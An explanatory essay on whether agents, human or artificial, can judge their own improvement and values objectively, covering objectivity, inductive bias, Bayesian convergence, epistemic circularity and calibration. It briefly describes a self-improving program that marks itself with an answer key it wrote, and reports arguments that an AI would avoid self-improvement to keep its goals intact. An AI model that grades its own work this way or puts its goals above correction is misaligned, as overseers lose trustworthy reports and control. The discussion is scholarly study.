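# Can any agent, human or artificial, judge its own improvement and values objectively?

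## What does it mean to be objective about oneself?

Self-improvement is a change that an agent makes to its own abilities or values because it judges the result to be better. People do it when they study, practise or try to break a habit. Computer programs can do it in a limited sense, by writing a new version of their own code, testing it and switching to it. Philosophers, psychologists, logicians and AI researchers have each worked on part of the question of whether an agent can judge its own improvement objectively when it uses the same faculties that it is judging.

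Suppose a person who has spent a year reading history and philosophy asks whether it has made her wiser. She thinks it has, because she notices weak arguments that would once have convinced her, and some of her old opinions embarrass her. But she is judging those opinions with a mind that the reading has changed. If the reading had only made her glib, her old opinions might embarrass her just as much.

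A program might have to decide whether to install a rewritten version of itself. It runs checks on the new version, compares the results with its own, and either installs the new version or discards it. The checks are part of the program. If they contain a mistake, the program may install a worse version, which will then evaluate the next one with the same faulty checks or with checks it has rewritten.

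We can say that the program above "decides" and "judges", even if only as metaphor, because it has a procedure that turns evidence into a verdict and it acts on the verdict. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, likewise treats all talk of an AI system's goals, beliefs and fears as metaphor, and says that his arguments need only a system that acts as if it had them.

Speculation about the program case goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build a still better one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". Yampolskiy (2015) quotes that passage together with one from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who expected such a machine to improve "both itself and its model of itself". Minsky's phrase bears more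 directly on self-judgement, because a machine would presumably use its model of itself to tell whether it had improved. In his account, that model would change along with the machine.

### Four senses of "objective"

Aikin observes in *A Pluralist Theory of Objectivity* that people who disagree about a finding often turn out to disagree about what counts as objective. In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, Heather Douglas (2013) distinguishes eight senses of the word and argues that none reduces to another and that each is a matter of degree. Four senses matter most for an agent that judges itself, though they don't correspond one-to-one with any of hers.

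Standpoint-free objectivity means judging from no particular point of view, so that nothing in the verdict depends on who judges. Nagel (1979), in *The Limits of Objectivity*, describes the way towards it as stepping back from one's view of the world and forming a new conception that has the old view as its object. Douglas leaves knowledge independent of all human knowers off her list, on the practical ground that nobody yet has a way to tell whether a given piece of knowledge has that property. (She wonders in passing whether meeting some non-human knowers and comparing notes would help.)

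A judgement is accurate if it agrees with the facts, whatever standpoint the judge reached it from. Kukla (2008) defines objectivity in the broadest sense as "epistemic accountability to the real", and reports the view of standpoint epistemologists that some positions give better access to objective truths than others. On that view, a standpoint can make an accurate judgement possible. Calibration is closely related to accuracy but applies to stated confidence. Of the claims that a calibrated judge holds with 80% confidence, 80% are true.

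Impartiality means giving one's own interests, work or values no extra weight because they are one's own. Under Douglas's closely related "detached" objectivity, a reasoner may not use values in place of evidence, so a person's wish to have become wiser is not evidence that she has. Douglas distinguishes this from a ban on all values. A person can rationally think some errors worse than others and guard against them more carefully, so someone who dreads complacency may reasonably demand more proof of her own progress than of anyone else's.

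Procedural objectivity belongs to a method or a community of critics, not to a single mind. Douglas uses the term more narrowly, for processes that give the same result whoever carries them out, and uses "interactive" objectivity for what a group achieves when its members have to argue with one another. The philosopher Helen Longino, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, considers a method of inquiry "objective to the degree that it permits transformative criticism". The idea also has everyday uses outside science. *on the limits of self reflection*, a LessWrong forum post by a bank employee who works on AI safety, describes forms of observation at the bank that are not self-reflective, and perhaps cannot be.

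An agent can be objective about itself in one of these senses but not in another, as in this example. Ines and Omar answer the same 100 multiple-choice questions, and each gets 70 right. Before anyone marks the papers, they each read both papers and estimate how likely each answer is to be right.

| Judge | Confidence in each of own answers | Confidence in each of the other's answers | Share actually right, both papers |
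| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ines | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Omar | 90% | 90% | 70% |

Ines is perfectly calibrated about herself, but she is not impartial. She gives both papers 70% when the names are covered, so she takes 20 points off Omar's answers only because she knows they are his. Omar is impartial, since he treats the two papers alike, but he is 20 points too confident about both.

Even about her own paper, Ines is calibrated but not very accurate, because she cannot tell which 30 of her answers are wrong. A student who gave 100% to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one would be no better calibrated but would know far more. Ines's 70% is correct, though it is not standpoint-free. It depends on what she has read, and someone with a different education would have reached a different figure.

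The papers then go to a marker whose answer key has five wrong entries. Every marker who uses that key will give Ines the same score, so the marking is procedurally objective in Douglas's narrow sense, but the score may be off by up to five points. Whether 70 is a pass also depends on where the examiners set the pass mark, and Douglas points out that fixed thresholds like this involve a value judgement even though they remove the marker's discretion.

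### Performance, improvement and values

The person who asks whether she is wiser could be asking at least three questions: how well she reasons now, whether the year of reading made her better, and whether the things she has come to care about are worth caring about. These questions differ in how far she can check her answers against anything outside herself.

Once the task is clear, outside facts usually settle how well an agent performs. Ines got 70 answers right, whatever she believes about it. Whether a chess program won its game or a forecaster's storm arrived is also a matter of fact. A judge can still get these facts wrong, but other people can check them.

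Whether a change made the agent better is partly a question of that kind. Answering it means comparing the agent's performance before and after the change, and also working out whether the change caused the difference, since the person might have grown wiser during the year without reading any books. A program has an advantage here because it can keep its old version and run both versions on the same tasks, while the person has only her memory and whatever she wrote down at the time. If the agent's aim is to win at chess, the comparison is straightforward, because the rules define winning and the version that wins more is the better player.

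Most aims don't come with a scoring rule. Suppose the program answers questions and scores any version of itself by *p* − *wt*, where *p* is the percentage of answers it gets right, *t* is the number of seconds it takes per answer, and *w* is the number of percentage points it would give up to save a second. The old version gets 90% right and takes 10 seconds, while the rewritten version gets 85% right and takes 2 seconds. The rewrite also changed *w* from 0.5 to 1.

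- By the old rule (*w* = 0.5) the old version scores 85 and the new one 84, so the change made things worse.
- By the new rule (*w* = 1) the old version scores 80 and the new one 83, so the change was an improvement.

Anyone with a stopwatch and an answer key would get the same figures for *p* and *t*. But the two versions disagree about how many mistakes a saved second is worth, and measurement can't settle that. The person who studied for a year may be in the same position. If she now reaches conclusions more slowly and carefully, she may call this wisdom, though she would once have called it dithering.

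In the blog essay *The Betterness Explosion*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines someone who discovers the basics of a general theory of what makes things better. This person uses the theory to improve his health, wealth and work habits, and then to improve the theory itself, which lets him improve everything else faster. The theory is both his standard for what counts as better and one of the things he is improving. When he revises it, he has to judge the revision by the old theory, the new one, or another standard he has not yet named.

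It is even harder to judge whether an agent's values are good, because philosophers disagree about whether there is any objective fact to find. An agent can check some facts about its values. A person who says she values honesty can discover that she lies every week, or that her honesty conflicts with another thing she values, such as loyalty to a friend. Neither discovery settles whether honesty is worth valuing. People who believe in objective moral facts hold that she could be right or wrong about that too, even if no instrument can measure it, while people who reject such facts hold that she can judge one value only by other values she already has. The weight *w* in the program's formula is a minor example of such a value, so whenever the scoring rule can be revised, judging improvement also involves judging values.

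### The claim that only a perfectly objective agent could avoid conflict

Humans have several kinds of conflict over what is better. One person can have conflicting wishes, such as for revenge and for peace. A person's earlier and later selves can disagree, as when someone makes a resolution in January and resents it in March. Separate agents can also disagree, each thinking itself right. The term "human-type conflict" covers all of these, whether or not the agents are human.

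Writers on AI have described similar conflicts that machines might have. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that an AI would not have the human tension between spite and harmony, but might have tensions between stranger drives that it would have to sort out if it reflected on them. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, a forum essay, discusses conflict between versions of the same agent. An agent that makes itself more capable may produce a successor that no longer shares its goals, and the essay concludes that an agent that understood this would hold back from improving itself unless it could guarantee that its goals would survive. Salib makes a similar argument about separate agents, saying that any entity, human or artificial, that builds an AI more capable than itself risks creating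 a powerful competitor if it has no reliable way to give the new system its own goals.

In informal debate about self-improving AI one meets a claim that connects conflict of this sort with objectivity. It has no standard text and no recognised author. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. To improve itself, an agent needs a verdict on what is better.
2. A verdict that is not objective leaves room for dispute.
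3. So only a perfectly objective agent could improve itself without human-type conflict.
4. No agent is perfectly objective.

From steps 3 and 4 it follows that no agent, however capable, can improve itself and stay free of human-type conflict.

Step 1 nearly follows from the meaning of the word. A program that installed random rewrites of itself might happen to make some helpful changes, but it would not be making them because it judged the result to be better. Step 2 covers verdicts that depend partly on the judge. Another agent, or the same agent at a later date or in another frame of mind, can reach a different verdict without any of them having made a mistake that the others could point to. The two scoring rules above are an example. Step 3 treats the possibility of such disagreement as a possibility of conflict.

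In steps 3 and 4, "perfectly objective" means standpoint-free, accurate and impartial, with no error. In the exam example, a perfectly objective judge would give 100% to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one, no matter who wrote the paper, and without depending on any particular education or point of view. If there are facts about values, the judge would also have to judge its own values this well. The usual argument for step 4 is that every actual agent starts from a particular standpoint, with limited information and a way of reasoning it did not choose.

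*The Superwisdom Thesis*, an essay posted to an online forum, is the closest published argument to this claim, but it reaches the opposite conclusion. It agrees that self-improvement depends on a judgement about what is better. In its account, an agent first recognises value, then sees how far it falls short, and only then becomes motivated to improve. However, the essay holds that value is an objective feature of the world, as discoverable as the fact that a sphere encloses the most volume for its surface area. It argues that any system able to improve itself repeatedly would have the general pattern recognition needed to detect such value in ethics as well as in geometry. Sufficiently advanced systems would therefore agree on the fundamentals, with some variety in how they express them, and could not keep goals that contradict what they had recognised. The essay in effect rejects step 4,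 at least for superintelligent machines, and expects them to look after humanity because they will see that humanity is valuable.

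## Can any reasoner do without a starting point of its own?

Step 4 of the claim, that no agent is perfectly objective, usually rests on the observation that every agent has a starting point. But an agent might be able to overcome its starting point, either by reasoning its way to a view that no longer depends on its own position or by gathering so much evidence that its original opinions stop mattering. Philosophers have argued mostly about the first route, and statisticians and computer scientists about the second.

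### Stepping back

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel asks how people can reconcile their ability to consider the world from no particular point of view with having a particular point of view of their own. His 1979 lectures use physics to show how people step back from their own view. They first realise that things cause their perceptions by acting on their bodies. They then notice that the same things also affect other objects and could exist unperceived, so a thing's real nature need not resemble how it looks. Finally, they try to describe that nature without mentioning how it appears to any perceiver. The description leaves out colours, smells and tastes, and keeps a structure that a rational creature with quite different senses could also understand.

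A person can do something similar with herself. In Nagel's account, she treats her own experiences as data and asks what the world must be like for it to look this way to her. The woman who wonders whether a year of reading has made her wiser could ask what such a year does to most people, and how many of them overrate its effect. That would be better than trusting her embarrassment at her old opinions. But she still has to decide which people resemble her and how much their cases count, and she makes those decisions with the mind that the reading has changed. She can examine those decisions too, but then she relies on another judgement that she has not examined.

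Nagel has another reason for thinking that the process must stay incomplete. Even with a very complete objective theory of a cockroach's sense of taste, he says, we would not know exactly how scrambled eggs taste to the cockroach. He holds that no objective intelligence, however powerful, could get past this limit, and that an objective conception of the world is false unless it includes the fact that it is incomplete. He still rejects giving up on objectivity, which he thinks would be like giving up axioms in mathematics because they cannot capture everything.

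If Nagel is right, no agent has a view that is both standpoint-free and complete, but some individual judgements may still not depend on a standpoint. For example, a view that leaves out how eggs taste to a cockroach can still be right about how many games a chess program won.

### A description that any investigator could reach

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that some human beliefs could be largely free of the human standpoint. Together they would form what he called the absolute conception, "a conception of the world that might be arrived at by any investigators", however different from us. In *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*, Putnam illustrates the idea with two people on a hill. Elmer looks down at Ermintrude from the top, and each looks tiny to the other. A description of their sizes and positions, together with the laws of optics, explains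 both views, and both people can accept it. Williams expected an ideal physics to do the same for all our local ways of describing the world, such as calling grass green or a day hot.

He thought that statements outside the absolute conception could still be true. Grass is green, for example, even though aliens with other eyes might have no such concept. He thought ethical statements could be true as well, but he distinguished ethics sharply from science. When scientists converge on an answer, the best explanation may be that it describes how things are, but he thought that if everyone converged on the same general ethical outlook, there would have to be some other explanation.

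Hilary Putnam rejected the idea of a God's-eye view, a description of the world that does not depend on the describer's own concepts. He argues that Williams's absolute conception cannot explain how people come to have their local views, or how they could arrive at the absolute conception itself, as Williams wanted it to. Such an explanation has to treat people's words and thoughts as being about something. Even "convergence" means agreement in belief. But Williams conceded that nobody can reduce meaning and belief to physics. A description in purely physical terms could therefore predict which noises physicists will make, but it couldn't explain how those noises describe anything. Putnam's *Reply to Bernard Williams' 'philosophy as a humanistic discipline'* (2001) argues that the absolute conception has to include at least one notion such as meaning or belief, which Williams's own concessions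 rule out.

The best reply is to claim less. Williams had already written that the most ambitious version of his idea, a single science that explains humans, nature and its own success, must fail. He thought we should at least be able to make sense of how natural science can be absolute knowledge, and of why we cannot agree on how much else is absolute knowledge. Putnam quotes Williams's protest that he never took physics to be the ultimate metaphysical truth. On this reading, an explanation of how we reached a belief may use any human concepts, provided that the belief itself doesn't depend on human peculiarities. For example, a surveyor's map can give the height of a hill correctly, even if we have to refer to her eyesight and training to explain how she drew it. *Is Knowledge What It Claims to Be?*, a 2013 paper that takes up Putnam's criticisms, likewise defends the absolute conception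 "or something close enough to it".

Putnam would answer that the map describes the hill only because people read it as a map. That seems true, but it doesn't make the height of the hill depend on who measures it. Williams also complained, in his *London Review of Books* piece on *Realism with a Human Face*, that Putnam's own "internal realism" has little content, because its formulae rule out only what anyone would think mad, such as the idea that there was no sun until people existed to describe it.

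Williams's weaker claim, even if true, is about where inquiry could end. His investigators don't start with the absolute conception, so they need a method for reaching it.

### What a learner has to assume

David Wolpert's "no-free-lunch" theorems, which he began to publish in the 1990s, limit how far a learning method can be neutral and rely on the data alone. The central result, as Wolpert summarises it in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), is that if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning methods perform equally well on cases they have not yet seen.

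Suppose there are four inputs, each labelled "yes" or "no", so there are 16 possible labellings. A learner sees the first three labels and guesses the fourth. Whatever the first three are, exactly two of the 16 labellings fit them, one ending in "yes" and one ending in "no", so any guess is right for one and wrong for the other. There are eight ways to label the first three inputs, so every learner is right for 8 of the 16 labellings, or 50%.

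One learner guesses whichever label was more common among the first three, a second guesses the less common label, and a third always guesses "yes". Of the 16 labellings, ten have at most one label that differs from the rest, and six have two of each.

| Learner | Right, out of the 10 fairly uniform labellings | Right, out of the 6 evenly split labellings | Right, out of all 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
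| Guesses the more common label | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Guesses the less common label | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Always guesses "yes" | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The first learner does well when the labels are fairly uniform and badly when they are not. If the labels are evenly split, the first three always include two of one label and one of the other, so the fourth must be the label that has appeared only once.

An agent might try to get round this by testing its own methods and keeping the best. Wolpert describes two scientists who choose from the same fixed list of methods. The first uses cross-validation: she holds back some of her data, sees which method predicts it best, and adopts that method. The second runs the same test and adopts the method that did worst. Each scientist's procedure is itself a rule for getting from data to predictions, so the theorem applies to both, and averaged over all possible problems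 neither does better than the other. Self-testing therefore doesn't remove the need for an assumption.

None of this shows that the two scientists would do equally well in our world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, point out that the equal average over all problems amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the next label is still fifty-fifty however many examples the learner has seen. Wolpert agrees that the theorems give no reason to believe in such a world. But a world can depart from the equal average in ways that favour either scientist, so he thinks that anyone who prefers one method must argue that our world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must also justify his equal average, and has not done so.

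The two sides partly agree, because Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a weaker theorem that makes no assumption about which problems are likely. Under this theorem, every method that uses only data does badly in some situation where another method does well. Every such method has an inductive bias, a built-in leaning that fits some situations better than others. They argue that many standard methods make this bias explicit, since the user has to supply a set of hypotheses along with the data. Learning theory can then show that the method does as well as possible relative to that set. A reasoner can justify its method in this way while acknowledging that it has a starting point.

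This is the strongest support so far for step 4, but only for the standpoint-free part of perfect objectivity. A biased learner can still be accurate. If the world contains only the ten fairly uniform labellings, all equally likely, the first learner is right 80% of the time, and becoming more neutral would not make it more accurate.

### How evidence can outweigh a starting point

A prior is the probabilities a reasoner assigns before seeing the evidence. Suppose Ines and Omar, who took the exam in the earlier example, disagree about whether the answer key is wrong on question 12. Ines gives a probability of 0.9 that it is wrong, and Omar gives 0.1. They then find evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if the key is wrong than if it is right. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, they each multiply their odds that the key is wrong by 1,000.

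- Ines goes from 9 to 1 to 9,000 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.9999.
- Omar goes from 1 to 9 to about 111 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.991.

Their disagreement has shrunk from 80 percentage points to less than one. Neither has become neutral, and Omar is still more doubtful than Ines, but the difference would hardly matter in practice. To get this close, they had to agree that the evidence was 1,000 times more likely if the key was wrong. If Omar had suspected Ines of forging the evidence, he would have multiplied by a much smaller number, and that suspicion would also have been part of his starting point.

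The method also needs a starting probability above zero. A reasoner who starts at a probability of one in a million reaches about 0.001 after one such piece of evidence, 0.5 after a second independent piece and 0.999 after a third. But a reasoner who starts at zero stays there, since 1,000 times zero is zero. By the same arithmetic, a reasoner who starts out certain stays certain.

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about when opinions merge. Let *P* and *Q* be the probabilities that two reasoners assign to everything they might ever observe. *P* is "absolutely continuous" with respect to *Q* if *P* gives probability zero to every event that *Q* gives probability zero. In other words, *Q* must not completely rule out anything that *P* considers possible. Suppose this holds, and both reasoners update on the same growing record of observations *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ.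 Then, as *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states the result,

sup |*P*(*D* | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ) − *Q*(*D* | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ)| → 0 as *t* → ∞,

where *D* ranges over future events and "sup" picks out the largest gap between the two forecasts. This happens with probability one according to *P*. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition is also essentially necessary. The reasoners need not share a prior, as they must in Robert Aumann's theorem on agreement.

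*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses the same theorem to show how a reasoner's forecasts can come to match the truth as well as other reasoners' forecasts. If she spreads her prior over a list of hypotheses and gives the true one some positive weight, her forecasts merge with the true probabilities. The true one has to be on the list, though. Suppose two people consider only two possibilities, that a coin is fair or that it lands heads 90% of the time, but it really lands heads two-thirds of the time. A long run of tosses will be far more probable on the first hypothesis than on the second, so both people will come to agree, wrongly, that the coin is almost certainly fair.

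The theorem also sets no deadline. Two people whose forecasts are certain to merge eventually may still disagree for the rest of their lives.

### Certainty of one's own success

These convergence results limit how a Bayesian, a reasoner that applies Bayes' rule to a prior, can judge its own reliability. For any yes-or-no question that the complete, infinite record of observations would settle, it must assign probability one to eventually reaching the right answer. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) argues that this makes a kind of arrogance compulsory ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). He presents this as a sharper objection related to one that the statistician Philip Dawid raised in the 1980s.

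For some problems the confidence is reasonable. A reasoner estimating how often a coin lands heads is essentially guaranteed to close in on the true figure if her prior gives some probability to every range of possible answers. Belot contrasts this with a harder task, in which someone reveals an endless string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and the reasoner has to judge whether it is the binary expansion of a rational number. A number is rational if its digits eventually repeat, so no finite stretch of digits can show whether the number is rational.

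Suppose the reasoner is open-minded in Belot's sense, meaning that whatever she has seen so far, some further run of digits would bring her probability to at least one half, and another would bring it below one half. A sequence can keep alternating between such runs, so that she never settles. Belot proves that failure is typical in a topological sense. The sequences on which she succeeds form a "meagre" set, which is made up of a countable list of pieces, each of which further digits could always rule out. She nevertheless gives this set probability one.

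Belot notes that every prior in such a setting gives probability zero to some topologically large set of possibilities. He calls this "some very strong a priori bias that is immune to empirical refutation". A similar point survives the no-free-lunch debate, though the mathematics is different.

It isn't obvious that topology is a good guide to what a reasoner should expect. Zaffora Blando mentions in *Pride and Probability* that the sequences in which 1 makes up half of the digits in the long run also form a meagre set. They are therefore untypical by Belot's standard, even though a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability one. She also finds many natural problems on which Bayesian success is typical in both senses, but every sufficiently complex kind of problem includes some on which it is not.

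Other philosophers have tried to answer the objection. Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that most of the worry goes away if we consider a very large but finite number of observations. Elga (2016), in *Bayesian humility*, lets reasoners drop countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs equals the sum of their separate probabilities. A reasoner who drops the rule may doubt her own eventual success. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) objects that the resulting probabilities are deceptive rather than modest.

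Mathematicians are still working out what a reasoner loses by dropping countable additivity. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, found a counterexample to a 2021 theorem about when a strong form of convergence to the truth holds without it.

Belot's criticism matters to an agent that wants to check itself, even if Bayesians can answer it. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, whom Zaffora Blando quotes, says it makes no sense to ask a Bayesian why she believes she will not fail, because her degrees of belief already exclude failure. This is a fair defence of her consistency, but it also means that her certainty comes from her prior, and she would have been just as certain with a prior that misled her. As Zaffora Blando says, the theorem doesn't establish that Bayesian methods are reliable from a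 third-person standpoint.

### Facts and values

Another of Belot's examples is a coin that favours either heads or tails, and may be a nickel, a dime or a quarter. Tossing it will reveal which side it favours. But the type of coin doesn't affect how likely each result is, so the tosses don't change the reasoner's odds on which type it is. If Ines starts out 90% sure that it is a dime and Omar 10% sure, they will still be 90% and 10% sure after a million tosses, although they could settle the question by looking at the coin.

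The two versions of the question-answering program, which disagree about how much accuracy a saved second is worth, are in a similar position, but unlike with the coin, there may be nothing they can look at to settle the question. Suppose one of their two weights is correct. Any measurement of the program's speed and accuracy is equally likely whichever weight is correct, so no number of tests will change the odds they give each weight.

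This doesn't prove that there are no facts about values. Nagel believes there are some, and that people can correct their values by stepping back from them. But he says that stepping back produces a new set of values, and that any test of that set also depends on values. Williams opposed realism about ethics, as Moore emphasises in *Realism and the Absolute Conception* (2009). The merging of opinions can't settle their disagreement, because it needs evidence that is likelier on one hypothesis than on the other. Anyone who expects advanced reasoners to converge on the same values, as *The Superwisdom Thesis* does, would have to say what that evidence could be.

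## Can a reasoner check its own reliability?

A test can measure how often the question-answering program is right, although no test can show which of its two weights is correct. A reasoner might therefore judge how far to trust itself by looking at its record rather than its values, but it would have to read that record with the same faculties whose reliability it wanted to check.

### Using a faculty to test itself

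Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. Someone looks out of the kitchen window and believes there is a goldfinch outside. A second person can check by looking, but then she relies on her own eyes. A camera doesn't help, because somebody has to look at the photograph, and if another instrument reads the photograph, somebody has to read that instrument. Alston even imagines a science of ecology exact enough to calculate the goldfinch's location, as astronomers calculated Neptune's before anyone had seen it, but that science would still rest on observations.

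Alston calls a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises that come from that source. He finds it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic. Such arguments are epistemically circular, but they don't assume the conclusion outright. Suppose someone checks a large sample of perceptual beliefs, finds that 97% are true, and concludes that perception is reliable. Her conclusion isn't among her premises, but if asked why she accepts those premises, she would eventually have to say that she trusts perception.

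Alston thinks such an argument can justify its conclusion, even though it looks worthless. On many theories of perception, a person is justified in believing there is a tree in front of her if it looks that way and she has no strong reason to doubt it. She doesn't first have to show that her eyes are reliable. If these theories are right, she can be justified in believing each item in her sample, and the sample supports the conclusion.

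A person may believe she sees a tree because it looks like one. Alston argues that if she also needs a justified belief that such appearances are reliable, then she needs another justified belief that the appearance and the first belief about reliability together form a reliable basis, and so on without end. The demand has to stop somewhere, and he sees no reason why it shouldn't stop with the appearance itself.

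Alston does find two limits to a circular argument. It cannot rationally persuade a person who truly distrusts her senses, because she would reject the premises. It also cannot give "full reflective assurance", which a person would have only if she had shown by argument that every premise she used was justified. To show that she is justified in believing there is a tree in front of her, for example, she needs a general principle about when perceptual beliefs are justified. On Alston's view of justification, she can defend that principle only by showing that perception is reliable, which is what she was trying to show in the first place. So she may be justified in trusting her senses without ever being able to show it completely.

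### A gauge that confirms itself

If circular arguments can justify their conclusions, a reasoner might be able to prove its own reliability far too easily. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel raised this worry with an example about a driver called Roxanne, who has never checked whether her petrol gauge works. Her reasoning, which Melchior (2020), in *The persuasiveness puzzle about bootstrapping*, sets out in steps, goes roughly as follows:

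1. She reads the gauge and comes to believe that the tank is full.
2. She sees that the gauge reads "F".
3. She infers that the gauge reads "F" and the tank is full, so the gauge is accurate this time.
4. She does the same on many other days.
5. She concludes that the gauge is reliable.

Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Titelbaum explains in *Tell Me You Love Me* that Vogel meant it as a counterexample to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process formed it. Roxanne's gauge does work, so reliabilism seems to count her beliefs about the tank as justified. Her later steps use only eyesight, logic and induction, yet she has plainly learned nothing about whether the gauge is reliable.

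After ten days, her method would show ten apparent successes out of ten whether the gauge worked or was stuck on "F". Because that result is equally likely either way, it should not change her odds that the gauge works. If she had compared the gauge with the amount of petrol the pump delivered before the tank was full, the two could have disagreed.

This suggests that the better kind of circular argument, unlike Roxanne's, can turn up evidence against its own conclusion. A person who tests her senses with her senses may find that they misled her, since a second look at the goldfinch may show that it was a yellow leaf, and touch can contradict sight. She could still miss a fault that affected all her senses in the same way.

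The same difference matters when the program tests its rewritten versions. If a new version writes the answer key by answering the questions, and is then marked with that key, it will score 100% however bad it is. It can score badly if the program instead compares its forecasts with later measurements, though the program must still read those measurements correctly.

### Trusting oneself anyway

The philosopher Richard Foley and others reply to the problem of circularity that some trust in oneself is unavoidable and can still be reasonable. A person who stopped trusting all her faculties would have none left to think carefully with. *Circularity and Stability* supports the claim that self-trust is unavoidable. It argues that neither Alston's appeal to practical rationality nor the philosopher Ernest Sosa's appeal to coherence lets us evaluate our sources of belief from outside, and concludes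 that we have no alternative to an internal view.

The second half needs more support, since a person with terrible faculties can't avoid relying on them either. One possible answer is that theories of knowledge can hardly do without some self-trust. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, many contemporary accounts let people gain knowledge through circular arguments, although most of us feel that something is wrong with such arguments. A more practical answer is that people can trust their faculties in general and still doubt a particular verdict. The woman who asks how many people overrate the effect of a year's reading relies on her own reasoning, but it may still lead her to doubt that she has become wiser.

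### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be well calibrated

A Bayesian reasoner's trust in itself is exact and rather alarming. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) considers a weather forecaster who states each day the probability of rain the next day, and who knows how all his earlier forecasts turned out. The forecaster is "coherent", which means that his probabilities obey the laws of probability, so nobody could get him to accept a set of bets on which he was certain to lose.

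Now choose some of the days as a test set, using any rule that relies only on information available the day before. The rule might pick every day, or every day for which he said about 30%. Of the test days among the first *k* days, let *p*ₖ be the proportion on which it rained, and let *π*ₖ be his average forecast. Dawid proved that if the test set keeps growing without end, then

*p*ₖ − *π*ₖ → 0 as *k* → ∞

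with probability one according to the forecaster. In other words, he must be certain that he will turn out to be well calibrated.

This happens because each forecast already includes everything he knows. Suppose rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. When he says 30%, he thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the outcome will be 0.7 above his forecast and a 0.7 chance that it will be 0.3 below. His expected error is therefore 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. It is also zero on every other day, whatever has happened before, so he is certain that his errors will average out to zero in the long run.

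Suppose the forecaster also names a temperature for each day that he thinks has a 50% chance of being too low. If 800 of the first 1,000 turn out to be too low, he may respond by naming higher temperatures. But his next forecast already takes those 800 days into account, so he must again give it exactly a 50% chance of being too low. In Dawid's words, he must "completely discount the possibility that he might be miscalibrated", however strong the evidence.

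A forecaster also cannot coherently correct his final probabilities. If it has rained on only 20% of the days for which he said 30%, it seems sensible to say 20% the next time he is inclined to say 30%, but he would then have two probabilities for the same event on the same information.

Dawid saw this as a problem for coherence. He thought no realistic forecaster would be so sure of himself, and wrote that his confidence in the universal applicability of the theory was "shaken". He advised treating one's probabilities like a computer forecasting system, and changing or replacing them if they are clearly doing badly. He admitted that this is incoherent and that nothing guarantees better results.

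The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's article, was less worried. He pointed out that coherence demands little, since even someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day can be coherent. No human could state the complete set of probabilities the theorem requires, because he would have to foresee every discovery that might ever influence him and say how it would. Kadane also noted that no finite run of bad forecasts proves that the forecaster will be wrong in the long run.

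Even so, a forecaster can be certain of his calibration and wrong about it. One of Dawid's examples is a forecaster who treats each day as a toss of the same coin with an unknown bias. After *r* rainy days out of *n*, he gives rain a probability of (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Suppose that each day's weather matches the previous day's 80% of the time. In the long run it rains on half of all days and he forecasts about 50% every day, so he looks calibrated. But on days that follow rain, it rains 80% of the time. He was certain that his forecasts would be calibrated on those days too, because the theorem also covers that subset.

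Dawid doubted that any prior, or set of starting probabilities, could avoid the problem, but he left the question open. Oakes (1985) settled it in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* by describing, for any prior, a world where the forecast never matches the true chance. When the forecaster gives rain a probability *x* of one half or less, the true chance is *x* + ½, and when *x* is more than one half, the true chance is 1 − *x*. It rains 80% of the time when the forecast is 30%, and 10% of the time when the forecast is 90%.

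The example shows that no prior guarantees calibration in every world. The forecaster's certainty that he is well calibrated therefore comes from his prior, like the certainty of success that Belot criticises, and isn't evidence that he is. The example gives no reason to expect bad forecasts of real weather, because real weather doesn't respond to forecasts.

### Methods that recommend themselves

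Which method of reasoning comes out best depends on the method used to evaluate them. The philosopher David Lewis compared this to several consumer magazines that each rank the consumer magazines. A reader would have to decide whose ranking to trust before using it to choose a magazine.

In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any rival. He argues that adopting any other kind would be unreasonable. In *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, he later wrote that immodesty seems to be a condition of stable trust. Anyone who trusted a modest method should start by taking its advice and replacing it.

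But immodesty is easy to achieve. Suppose we penalise a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, again counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Three people disagree about the chance of rain tomorrow, and each calculates the expected penalty for three possible forecasts.

| The person's own probability of rain | Expected penalty for saying 50% | Expected penalty for saying 70% | Expected penalty for saying 90% |
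| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

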